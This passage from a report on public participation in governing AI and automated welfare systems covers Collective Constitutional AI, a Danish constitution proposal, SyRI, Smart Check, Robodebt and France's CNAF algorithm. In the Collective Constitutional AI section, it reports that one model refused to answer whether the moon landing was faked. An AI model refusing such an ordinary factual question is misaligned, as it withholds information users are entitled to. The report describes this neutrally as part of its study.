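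This is a full veto, because each owner could keep material out alone and without giving a reason, but it has gaps. The team treated a missing file as permission, so an owner who had never heard of AI crawlers consented by default. The team checked only the largest domains, not the many small ones. People who post on a forum depend on its owner to refuse for them. A refusal in February 2025 came too late, because the team could not remove a site's influence from a finished model or recall copies that others had downloaded. To limit the harm to those whose text stayed in, the team used a training method that makes the model much less likely to repeat passages word for word.

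GPT-NL, a Dutch model, is instead trained on news articles only with the publishers' permission. The research organisation TNO is developing it with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, with funding from the national government. In 2025 the project reached an agreement with the country's news publishers that lets it train on their articles in return for a share of the model's income. A publisher that does nothing is left out, whereas under the Swiss rule it would be included. The publishers also have bargaining power, because a Dutch model needs good Dutch text and they own much of it. A publisher that dislikes how GPT-NL answers questions about the press can withhold future articles, but licensing its archive does not give it the right to write the model's values.

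### South Korea's dispute over who qualified

South Korea's state-run competition led to a public dispute that hardly concerned values. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams to develop a national model with government support, intending to eliminate some at each stage. In January 2026 it dropped two, Naver Cloud and NC AI. NC AI's overall score was too low. Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, was eliminated because its model processed images with a component whose trained weights came from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry held that this did not meet its requirement that teams develop their models independently.

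Naver defended the component as an engineering choice that it could reverse, not a sign that it lacked the skill to train its own, but it still lost its place. It accepted the decision and declined to compete for an extra place that the ministry opened. The ministry had set the requirement, judged who met it and controlled the support, so a team that disagreed had to persuade the body that had already ruled against it.

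Independence meant different things in Korea and Switzerland. Korea excluded a team because its model used part of a Chinese model to read images, while the Swiss team used a Chinese model to judge answers about politics and disclosed this. A rule about where a model's components come from can keep a country from depending on a foreign supplier, but it does not settle what the model should say or who should decide that.

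### The American experiment of 2023

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to write the principles themselves rather than rate a finished text. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company did not offer that category. They also screened out people who had never come across generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data.

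The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass", before adding any. Together they proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and proposals that training could not carry out, such as a demand that the AI report crimes.

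Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, and the product had to reach about 0.72. This prevented a large group from simply outvoting a small one, as it could have in a simple majority vote. In the hypothetical example below, the first group is twice the size of the second, and the two statements have the same overall support.

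| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Overall | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Included |
| B | 98% | 62% | 86% | 0.61 | Left out |

Neither group could get a statement in by itself, but either could keep one out if more than about 28 per cent of its members failed to agree with it. Each group therefore had something like a veto, though an unplanned one, because members did not know which group they were in or what the threshold would be. The researchers set the threshold afterwards by taking the most widely supported public statements until they had 95, the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own list of principles at the time. A longer company list would have let in more of the public's statements.

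The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as training instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained two models that differed only in their principles, one with the public's list and one with Anthropic's.

The public's list of principles and Anthropic's shared roughly half their ideas. The public's list put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. The models trained on the two lists did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked,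 this model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's list refused to answer.

The study did not directly measure how well either model followed its principles. It also compared only one pair of models, so the lower bias may be partly due to particular wording and might not recur with another thousand Americans. Still, it showed that members of the public can write principles that a developer can train on without making the model noticeably less capable.

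Anthropic kept the final decision. The participants had no say over the moderation, the threshold or whether any product would use their list. Abiri, the law professor who criticised Anthropic's constitution for lacking public authority, points out that its January 2026 version neither mentions the experiment nor adopts its lessons. He concludes that the company had evidence that public input worked and ignored it. This goes a little far, because the public's list did not say what to do when principles conflict, and a thousand Americans could not have authorised rules for users in dozens of countries. But these shortcomings were reasons to run a larger and better process, and Anthropic instead wrote a much longer document itself.

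### A constitution that records disagreement

The Swiss charter and the American list are each a single text that does not show who disagreed. In *Living constitutions*, a University of Southern Denmark proposal for a future Danish model, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) object to this. They argue that a national model serves people who differ about what is harmful or respectful, often because of their place in society. A text that hides those differences presents the views of one part of the population as everyone's and leaves later drafters no record of the alternatives.

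Under the proposal, the drafters would start from existing material. The first version of the constitution could draw on Danish surveys, professional ethics in fields such as medicine and social work, and existing law, which the constitution may add to but not undercut. Each provision should have a stated source, so that people can challenge the reason for it as well as the wording. Citizens could then propose new provisions or contest existing ones. A committee called the deliberative body would decide and give each provision one of three statuses.

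| Status | When it applies | What the constitution contains |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Discussion ends without serious objection | One text |
| Contested | Disagreement in good faith continues and follows social position | A primary text and one or more minority texts, with who proposed each and why |
| Underdetermined | The drafters deliberately leave the question open | Only what they can fix, such as a duty to obey whichever country's law applies |

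Human rights and absolute prohibitions count as settled from the start. The researchers expect most other provisions to be settled too. They make contested status hard to get by requiring whoever asks for it to show that the disagreement passes three tests.

Suppose Danish schools use the national model to plan lunches, and a draft provision has it include pork unless parents opt out. Some Muslim and Jewish parents object.

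| Test | An objection that passes | An objection that fails |
|---|---|---|
| It persists after informed discussion | Parents still object once they know how the menus work | Parents drop the objection on learning that every meal has an alternative |
| It belongs to a group and not just to individuals | Many families share it for religious reasons | One parent dislikes pork |
| It concerns values, not facts | Which families should have to ask for an exception | Whether menus without pork cost more |

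If the objection passes, the constitution gains a minority text with the same standing as the primary one, perhaps that menus leave out pork unless parents ask for it. The committee that drafts the primary text must also draft the minority text, because the researchers fear that a separate body would write it less well and put the minority at a disadvantage. The parents might still want to approve the wording, since the drafters may have voted against their position.

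The committee reconsiders contested provisions at every scheduled review. A minority text can become the primary one, as a dissenting opinion in a constitutional court sometimes becomes the law years later. If the disagreement fades, the provision becomes settled. The record also lets people notice when the same group loses every time, which may mean others have captured the process.

The second test is the most questionable. It keeps the document from filling up with personal preferences, but a small or scattered group may struggle to prove that it is a group. People who receive a particular benefit may never have met one another. The committee that judges the claim may also have written the text the group is challenging.

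### What the model does with a contested provision

Two texts of equal standing do not give a model planning school lunches a clear instruction. Beltoft and colleagues leave the choice of how to handle this to the people who train and deploy the model, and describe three options. The model could present the range of reasonable positions, so that the school sees both kinds of menu and picks one. It could follow the primary text by default and let a school switch to the minority text. Or it could refer the question to a person, such as the head teacher, which the researchers think is often right for high-stakes decisions in public services.

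The first and third of these options leave the decision to whoever uses the system. The second leaves it to the deployer, so a family at a school that never changes the setting gets the majority's menu every day. Equal standing in the constitution therefore does not guarantee equal treatment. Contested status is not a veto either, since the primary text remains usable while the dispute continues. The minority does gain a public record of its request and an alternative that a deployer can adopt without negotiating a new one.

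The Danish scheme might help, for example, with the Swiss preference for gradual change. Residents who want faster reform could ask the committee to mark that clause as contested. If they succeeded, a chatbot might describe both attitudes to reform instead of favouring one.

### The simulation

An open process is vulnerable to sabotage, so Beltoft and colleagues simulated it with 1,000 artificial citizens and a committee of 50 to see how much it could withstand. Developers held 25 seats, and citizens drawn at random held the other 25. The researchers assumed that every developer acted in good faith, and they varied the share of citizens who acted in bad faith.

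Each simulated run lasted 100 rounds. In each round, 20 citizens proposed a provision, and others reviewed existing provisions and could ask for them to be given contested status. The program labelled every provision as harmful or harmless, and committee members judged which it was. Honest members judged correctly 85 per cent of the time, while members acting in bad faith voted for harmful provisions 95 per cent of the time. A provision passed if at least half the committee supported it, and a run counted as a success if no more than 10 per cent of the provisions in the constitution were harmful.

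Saboteurs used one of two strategies. In "capture", they proposed harmful provisions. In "dilution", they proposed mostly harmless ones but contested everything they reviewed, to overload the committee. The researchers ran each setting 30 times and looked for the largest share of bad-faith citizens at which at least 95 per cent of runs still succeeded. That share was 55 per cent for capture, 80 per cent for dilution and 65 per cent when saboteurs were split between the two.

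The voting probabilities explain most of the result for capture. If half of all citizens act in bad faith, then on average half the citizens on the committee do too. With 25 honest developers, about three quarters of the committee acts in good faith, and the researchers call the process stable under that condition. The next table applies the same probabilities to a single harmful provision, which needs 25 votes to pass.

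| Citizens in bad faith | Average votes for it, with 25 developers | Average votes for it, with citizens only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Half | 17.5 | 27.5 |
| Three quarters | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| All | 27.5 | 47.5 |

A harmful provision usually fails when developers hold half the seats, even if most citizens want to do damage. Without developers, it usually passes once half the citizens want to do damage. The simulation therefore mainly measures how much protection a block of reliably honest members provides. In runs that varied the number of developers, with at least three quarters of citizens acting in bad faith, the typical constitution was almost entirely harmful when developers held a quarter of the seats and almost entirely harmless when they held three quarters.

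Some runs can also fail even when the average result is good, because chance may put an unusual number of saboteurs on one committee. When 60 per cent of citizens attempted capture, the typical run still produced a constitution that was 98 per cent harmless, but more than a quarter of runs failed.

Dilution did its damage by delaying decisions. Across all levels of sabotage, an average of 2,737 items were still waiting at the end of a run, compared with 444 under capture, and only 40 per cent of harmless proposals got into the document. The committee could handle only 20 items a round, so even when everyone was honest it finished with 465 items waiting. A real committee would need more staff, more time or a way to choose what to hear first, and whoever made that choice could keep a proposal from being heard without voting against it.

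### What a simulation cannot show

The simulation specified which provisions were harmful. In real disputes about values, people disagree about that, and each side may think the other is acting in bad faith. An impatient committee might see a parent who sincerely contests the lunch provision as a saboteur. The simulation also left out the groups that the second test depends on. Instead, it gave each provision a fixed chance of being the subject of genuine disagreement and gave honest members a 90 per cent chance of recognising it, a figure that no experiment supports.

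The simulated saboteurs acted independently, whereas a political party, a company or a foreign government would coordinate. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that they trained no model on the resulting constitutions. We don't yet know whether a model would follow a contested provision as intended, or whether Danes would regard the outcome as fair. The 55 per cent threshold is best read as a result of the simulation's assumptions, not as an estimate of how many hostile Danes the process could withstand. It still gives designers a reason to think about seats and workload before they launch such a process.

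### Who would choose the committee

The simulation defines developers as honest, and this is its most important assumption. In practice, the developer of a national model has its own interests, such as keeping its funding, releasing on time and avoiding embarrassment, and it might reasonably see a strict provision as a burden. Giving developers three quarters of the seats makes the simulated process nearly immune to hostile citizens, but it also lets developers decide everything without a single citizen's vote. Beltoft and colleagues concede that this protection reduces citizens' real power.

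Under the simulation's rules, half the votes are enough to pass a provision, so even an equal split between 25 developers and 25 citizens would give neither side a veto. Either group, if united, could pass a provision that everyone in the other group opposed. Requiring 26 votes would give both sides a veto but cause more deadlock.

Filling the citizens' seats by random draw is sensible, since nobody can hand-pick a friendly majority. But somebody still has to decide who enters the draw, and a list of voters would leave out children and many foreign residents, including asylum seekers, even though a public body may use the model to make decisions about them. Somebody also has to appoint the developers' representatives and set the number of seats. Beltoft and colleagues admit that the people who design the first procedure cannot get their authority from a procedure that does not yet exist,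 and ask these designers to be open about their mandate.

The simulated committee has no seats for the government, although a national model depends on government money. A ministry that disliked a provision could cut the budget or, like South Korea's, drop the developer from the programme. A parliament could reduce that risk by setting the committee's membership and funding in law and requiring the developer to train on the text the committee adopts.

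## Dutch and Australian benefit systems: what claimants could stop

Benefit claimants usually learn about an automated system after it has flagged them for investigation or sent them a bill. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis of SyRI, a Dutch national system for detecting fraud. Amsterdam dropped its own system, Smart Check, after a disappointing pilot in 2023. The Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people before conceding in November 2019 that a debt calculated this way was invalid. Claimants or their representatives objected to all three systems but had no veto over any of them.

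Only Smart Check definitely used machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases. Robodebt used simple arithmetic. The Dutch government described SyRI as a "simple decision tree" but kept the details secret, so the court could not check that description.

### The data that SyRI combined

From 2014, a Dutch law let municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and the immigration service pool their files in SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or risk indication system) to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), lists 17 permitted categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and health insurance. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that the list left out.

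Two or more of these bodies could ask the social affairs minister to run SyRI on a neighbourhood. An agency then replaced people's names with codes and compared the combined files with a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more for rarer signs, and anyone whose total reached a fixed threshold became a potential hit. The agency restored the names behind these hits and passed the data to government inspectors, who removed the hits they considered false alarms. The minister issued a "risk report" for everyone left. Participating bodies could use the report to start an investigation, and it could stay on a register for two years.

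In a hypothetical example, the threshold is 10 points, a sudden rise in savings adds 6, and a mismatch between two address records adds 5. A claimant with both scores 11, even if she inherited the money and one agency has her old address. An inspector might notice this and drop the case. If not, she could remain on the register without knowing, because the law did not require anyone to tell her.

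### Why the court struck down the law

Several organisations sued the Dutch state in March 2018, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, the campaign group Privacy First and the National Client Participation Council, a statutory body that represents benefit recipients. Two well-known writers sued with them. The trade union FNV joined the case later, and the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty supported it.

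The case depended on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with that right for a purpose such as the country's economic wellbeing, but only when necessary and proportionate. The court accepted that the Netherlands had a pressing need to fight benefit fraud. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls that part of the ruling somewhat disappointing. The claimants had argued that SyRI projects had found little fraud, but the court held that the state did not have to prove in advance that the system worked.

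The judges found the law disproportionate, mainly because of its secrecy. The government refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. Without the model, nobody outside the government could check which facts counted against a person or whether those facts indicated fraud. The judges could not see how people would defend themselves against a risk report. They also worried that the model would link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, especially since the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem neighbourhoods. A human check for false alarms did not solve these problems, because the inspectors' method was also secret.

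The court also objected to how SyRI projects were approved. Each participating body judged whether its own data were necessary, but no independent body examined the combined files before the minister went ahead. A national steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members were organisations with an interest in finding fraud.

### What the judgment left open

The Hague court found that a SyRI risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life, even if no investigation followed. It did not decide whether a report was an automated decision of the kind that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, generally prohibits. It also did not decide whether the SyRI legislation was clear enough for people to foresee its effects, or whether SyRI breached the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. The court identified a risk of discrimination but did not find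 that SyRI had discriminated against anyone.

The court also refused to order the government to publish its risk models or destroy the data it had collected. It held that risk profiling is not unlawful in itself, so parliament could try again with a more open law. In 2024 parliament passed a broader law on sharing data between public bodies, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect on four of the organisations and the people they represent. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* (2020) summarises the ruling more broadly, as an order to stop using SyRI. The difference in wording made little difference in practice because Privacy First represents everyone in the Netherlands. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

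The National Client Participation Council had the closest formal connection to benefit recipients of any party, but the court ruled its claims inadmissible, along with those of the two writers. Claimants therefore benefited from a case that other organisations won. Outside court, residents had some influence because they could put pressure on their city, which could veto its own participation. In July 2019, Rotterdam's mayor stopped a project in two neighbourhoods after residents and FNV had campaigned against SyRI.

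### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began Smart Check while the Netherlands was dealing with a childcare benefits scandal. The authorities had falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and an algorithm had played a leading role. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, city officials said in 2023 that they were building a "fair" algorithm. The non-profit newsroom investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and they published their findings in 2025.

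Smart Check was meant to help staff decide which new welfare applications needed closer investigation. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, lists three assessments the city carried out, on data protection, human rights and ethics. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution for each factor and adds them up, so staff can see how much each factor raised or lowered the score. It used 15 factors, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal much the same information. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

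Leaving out nationality did not remove the bias. In tests, the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The relevant comparison is between people who have done nothing wrong. If the model flags 30 of 100 such applicants in one group and 20 of 100 in another, the first group bears half as many unnecessary investigations again, whatever the model's overall accuracy. (Those figures are only an illustration.)

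The developers corrected the model by reweighting the training cases, giving some more influence than others. In later tests the two groups had similar rates of wrongful flags. This worked because the city knew which groups to compare. A correction for one characteristic can still shift errors to people who differ in another way, or fail when new applicants differ from past cases.

### The pilot and the Participation Council

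The city tried Smart Check on almost 1,600 real applications in 2023. The direction of its bias changed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The model was supposed to reduce unnecessary investigations, but it flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications with real problems. A pilot of this size gives only a rough estimate of bias in each subgroup, because each contains few applicants. It still showed that the good test results had not carried over to daily use.

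Amsterdam had also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the system because it feared discrimination and objected to treating people who needed help as possible fraudsters. A bias test could at least partly address the fear of discrimination, but not the second objection, because a system that treated every group equally would still screen all of them for fraud.

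The city heard the council's objection but went ahead with the pilot. Dutch municipalities must give benefit recipients a chance to advise on welfare policy, but they don't have to follow the advice. This counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. The council received information that most affected communities never get and could object while the model was still in development, but the final decision remained with the city's elected politicians.

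Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, saw Smart Check as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system. The best argument for his view is that caseworkers are biased too, and the city could measure and correct a model's bias more easily than theirs. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, thought that no technical adjustment could remove the risk to recipients' rights. The pilot did not settle this disagreement, because a better model might have passed it.

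The register lists Smart Check as "out of use", with an end date of September 2023. City leaders abandoned the project because of the pilot's results, after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. Amsterdam might have adopted the system over the Participation Council's objection if the pilot had gone well. After the project ended, investigations continued, with caseworkers choosing applications as they had before.

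### How Robodebt created a false debt

Australia based unemployment and student benefits on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly income. From 2015, Robodebt divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight. That is accurate for someone with a steady wage, but many benefit recipients work for part of the year or have irregular hours.

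Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year and then loses her job. For the second half, she correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of A$520 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

| While she is on benefits | Her real income | Income after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
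| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$520 | A$70 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,760 | A$910 |

The government paid her A$6,760 and now calculates that it should have paid A$910. It demands the difference, A$5,850, though she owes nothing. She can correct the calculation with payslips, but they may be from a job she left years ago. If she doesn't reply or can't find them, the averaged figure stands. The scheme in effect moved the burden of proof from the government to the claimant.

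The tax data did not contain the information that the law required, so better software would not have fixed the problem. The system used no machine learning.

### Tribunal rulings that changed one debt at a time

A person who disputed a Robodebt demand could ask the benefits agency for an internal review and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. He made several similar decisions that year, and other members also rejected debts calculated this way.

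Each ruling protected only the person who had appealed. The department could correct that person's account and keep using averaging on everyone else, because decisions at the tribunal's first level did not bind the department in other cases. The tribunal did not normally publish these decisions, so the next claimant might never learn that the same argument had already succeeded.

The department did not appeal against Carney's decisions. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second level, which did publish its reasoning, and from there the dispute could have reached the Federal Court. By not appealing, the department gave up a few debts but kept the scheme running. Carney's term expired in September 2017 and the government did not renew it. The tribunal had identified the central legal error more than two years before the government gave up the practice.

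An individual lawsuit could also end without a ruling on the system. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The government cancelled the debt before the court could decide the issue, which left her little to litigate.

### The court case, the class action and the royal commission

Victoria Legal Aid brought another case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken towards a supposed debt of about A$2,750. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that the debt was invalid. Eight days earlier, the government had stopped relying on averaging alone, and in May 2020 it promised refunds. The case formally concerned only Amato's debt, but the legal error was now recorded in a public court order, and the department could not easily treat it as an exception.

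Katherine Prygodicz led a class action for the others. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that the government had twice pursued her over a debt of more than A$14,000. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, it found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. The government had to return that money and cancel the remaining debts. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that the settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, mainly as interest.

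That settlement gave people little for the distress the scheme had caused. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people went deep into debt, some went without food, and some took their own lives. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, began work in August 2022. Its July 2023 report called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and found that it was neither fair nor legal. The commission also revealed legal advice from as early as 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with social security law.

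A royal commission cannot award compensation, but this one gave the claimants' lawyers, Gordon Legal, new evidence. They appealed against the 2021 settlement in September 2024, and the government agreed to a larger one a year later. Announcing it in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral" and blamed her party's opponents, who had run it. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

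| Payment | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds from 2020 | About A$751 million | Money the government had wrongly collected |
| First settlement, distributed in 2022 | About A$112 million | Mainly interest |
| New settlement, 2026 | A$475 million | Compensation for harm |
| Further costs of the new settlement | Up to A$73.5 million | Administration and lawyers |

SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* lists the further costs as up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million for lawyers. About 125,000 people registered, so each would get about A$3,800 if the compensation were divided equally. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who had not registered by 6 March 2026 would lose the right to compensation. Most of the 433,000 people in the first case therefore appear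 to have received none of the new money. The New Daily puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

### The French challenge to a family-benefits score

A case in France challenges an algorithm that the state still uses. The National Family Allowance Fund (CNAF) pays benefits to 13.8 million households and uses a statistical model to score the risk that a household is being overpaid. Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles* reports that the model looks for likely overpayments of more than €600 over six months, and that a human inspector decides whether to investigate.

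La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, asked for the source code after hearing from benefit recipients that investigators kept targeting the poorest. CNAF refused, arguing, as the Dutch government had, that disclosure would help people commit fraud. France's commission on access to documents held in December 2022 that CNAF could keep the current code secret but had to release older versions. Bastien Le Querrec, the group's lawyer, said in Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF* that CNAF released two old versions in 2023 with some criteria blacked out. The group ran simulations on them and found that signs of poverty, such as a low income, raised a household's score. Receiving a disability benefit could raise it too.

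In October 2024 the group and its allies went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Their application, translated in a version published by Amnesty International (2024), challenges CNAF's failure to respond to a request to stop using the system. After a set period, French law treats such silence as a refusal, which people can challenge in court. Because the case concerns the algorithm as a whole, the fund cannot end it by correcting one household's payments.

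CNAF changed its practice while the case was pending. In March 2025 it set up an ethics committee that includes representatives of benefit recipients. In January 2026 it introduced a new model and published the code. *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains both. According to Clubic, the committee can impose changes on an algorithm. That would give it a power that Amsterdam's Participation Council lacked, although recipients' representatives share the committee with lawyers and technology experts. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure for these changes. In November 2025, an ethics working group at CNAF met about the new model, noted a high risk of litigation over such models in Europe, and expected a debate about selecting people at random instead. Random selection would spread investigations evenly but would probably find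 fewer errors per investigation.

The new model did not satisfy the claimants, and ten more organisations joined them in January 2026, bringing the total to 25. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) cites an internal CNAF study that it says acknowledged discriminatory effects. In a February pleading, La Quadrature du Net (2026) added that the study covered both the old model and its replacement. The Defender of Rights, an independent French authority, supported part of their case. Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* quotes its opinion that a presumption of indirect discrimination "seems established". That would shift the burden of proof to CNAF, which could still try to justify the difference in treatment.

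The fund answers that the model only helps inspectors, and that fewer than 1 per cent of its 31.5 million checks in 2024 used it, though that could still mean up to 315,000 checks. The percentage is also a poor guide to how intrusive they were, since a check can range from comparing records to visiting a home and questioning the neighbours. According to CNAF's account of the new model, its offices also pick cases because of inconsistencies in a file or reports from other bodies.

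The claimants want the French court to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. They rely partly on the GDPR's rule against fully automated decisions, which the Hague court did not apply to SyRI. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Génération-NT describes this as a ban on any automated scoring with a significant impact, which is broader than the ruling. Whether the rule covers the French system depends largely on how often inspectors decline to investigate a household with a high score, because if they rarely do, the human decision is little more than a formality. The claimants expected a public hearing in spring 2026.

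### How long a remedy took and whom it helped

| | Time to a remedy | Who bore the cost | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Just over 22 months from the lawsuit, six years from the law | People under secret scrutiny; organisations that sued | The whole system lost its legal basis |
| Smart Check | Stopped in the year of its pilot | The city, and applicants it wrongly flagged | The city stopped using it for everyone |
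| Robodebt, tribunal appeals | Often months for one debt | Each person who appealed | None that the department had to recognise |
| Robodebt, Federal Court and class action | 2019 for the concession, 2026 for the latest compensation | People who had paid false debts, then taxpayers | Refunds for everyone in the affected group; later compensation only for those who registered |

The SyRI claimants succeeded fairly quickly because they could challenge the statute without waiting for someone to prove a wrongful accusation. Proving one would have been difficult, since people often did not know about their risk reports. But the organisations needed enough money and expertise to sue the state. The court awarded them €3,250.51 in costs, including €1,900.50 for lawyers, which was probably a small part of the real expense of nearly two years of litigation.

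In Australia, starting a case was easier than stopping the system. Anyone with a debt notice could appeal, but winning gave them no authority to act for other claimants. Many people paid without appealing because they trusted the calculation or could not face a dispute. A department that looked only at the number of appeals could wrongly conclude that these people agreed they owed the money.

Individual appeals are still useful. They can restore a person's income, and Carney explained the legal error correctly in rulings from the start. The complaint and explanation rights in the EU's AI Act may help people bring similar appeals, but would not by themselves make an agency apply the result to everyone. The royal commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level social security decisions that reach significant conclusions of law, which would let other claimants use a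 successful argument. A stronger rule would require the agency either to appeal against such a decision within a fixed time or to apply it to everyone in the same position. The agency would then have to review many cases after each important loss. One mistaken ruling could cause much unnecessary work, but the agency could correct the mistake by appealing. Under such a rule, Australia might have settled the legality of averaging in 2017.

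## Māori data and Indigenous consent

Amsterdam piloted Smart Check even though its Participation Council objected. Indigenous peoples can invoke free, prior and informed consent, a stronger standard under which a state should seek their agreement before it acts. Governments and Indigenous bodies disagree about whether a refusal must stop the state. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media controls the speech recordings and models it holds, but Māori bodies that objected to government decisions on trade and biometric data have gained at most a say in those decisions.

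### What Articles 19 and 32 require

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in September 2007. Article 19 requires states to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith, through their own representative institutions, before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them, "in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent" (United Nations, 2007). Article 32 has similar wording for projects that affect their lands or other resources.

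A ministry's decision to adopt an AI system would usually fall under Article 19 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The Declaration does not mention AI, but Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions. Article 11 requires states to provide redress when others take their cultural or intellectual property without consent.

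*Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council, explains the three adjectives. Consent is free if nobody has coerced or manipulated the people giving it. It is prior if consultation starts while the proposal is still being designed. Informed consent requires telling people, in a language they understand, about the proposal's scope, reasons, possible harms and reversibility. If a ministry signs a contract for a Māori-speaking chatbot and then asks Māori how it should greet callers, the consultation comes too late to count as prior, even if it is friendly and thorough.

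### Whether consent amounts to a veto

Article 10 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples forbids states to relocate Indigenous peoples without their consent, and Article 29 applies the same rule to storing hazardous materials on their land. Articles 19 and 32 instead make consent the aim of consultation, so states can argue that they need only seek agreement. When the United States endorsed the Declaration in 2010, it promised meaningful consultation with tribal leaders but did not accept that it always needed their agreement. New Zealand voted against the Declaration in 2007, partly because its government thought Articles 19 and 32 implied a veto over parliament, but endorsed it three years later.

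Indigenous bodies and scholars who defend a right to refuse start from self-determination, a people's right to decide its own future. In a study of consent, the UN Expert Mechanism argues that this right includes the freedom to accept or reject projects that affect a people. If a state could always go ahead after asking, consent would add little to consultation. The study requires consent when a measure is likely to have a significant and direct effect on a people's lives or land, but not for every minor measure. A state that proceeds after a refusal must prove that doing so is necessary and proportionate, and it enters what the Expert Mechanism calls a "legal grey area". The Expert Mechanism still avoids the word "veto" because it thinks arguments about the word undermine the legitimacy of consent.

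Canada's Supreme Court took a position between the two in 2014, in a case about land belonging to the Tsilhqot'in Nation. Once a court has recognised a people's title, the government needs their consent to use the land. It can override their veto only if a court finds that it has consulted them, has a compelling purpose, acts proportionately and does not deprive future generations of the land's benefits. Because the Declaration is not a binding treaty, an Indigenous people usually needs a national law or an agreement to enforce a refusal.

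Taking part without a veto can also weaken a people's position. In a case about limits on reindeer herds, Norway's Supreme Court cited the Sami Parliament's participation to support its decision, although the parliament had not consented. The UN study warns that such rulings may discourage Indigenous peoples from taking part.

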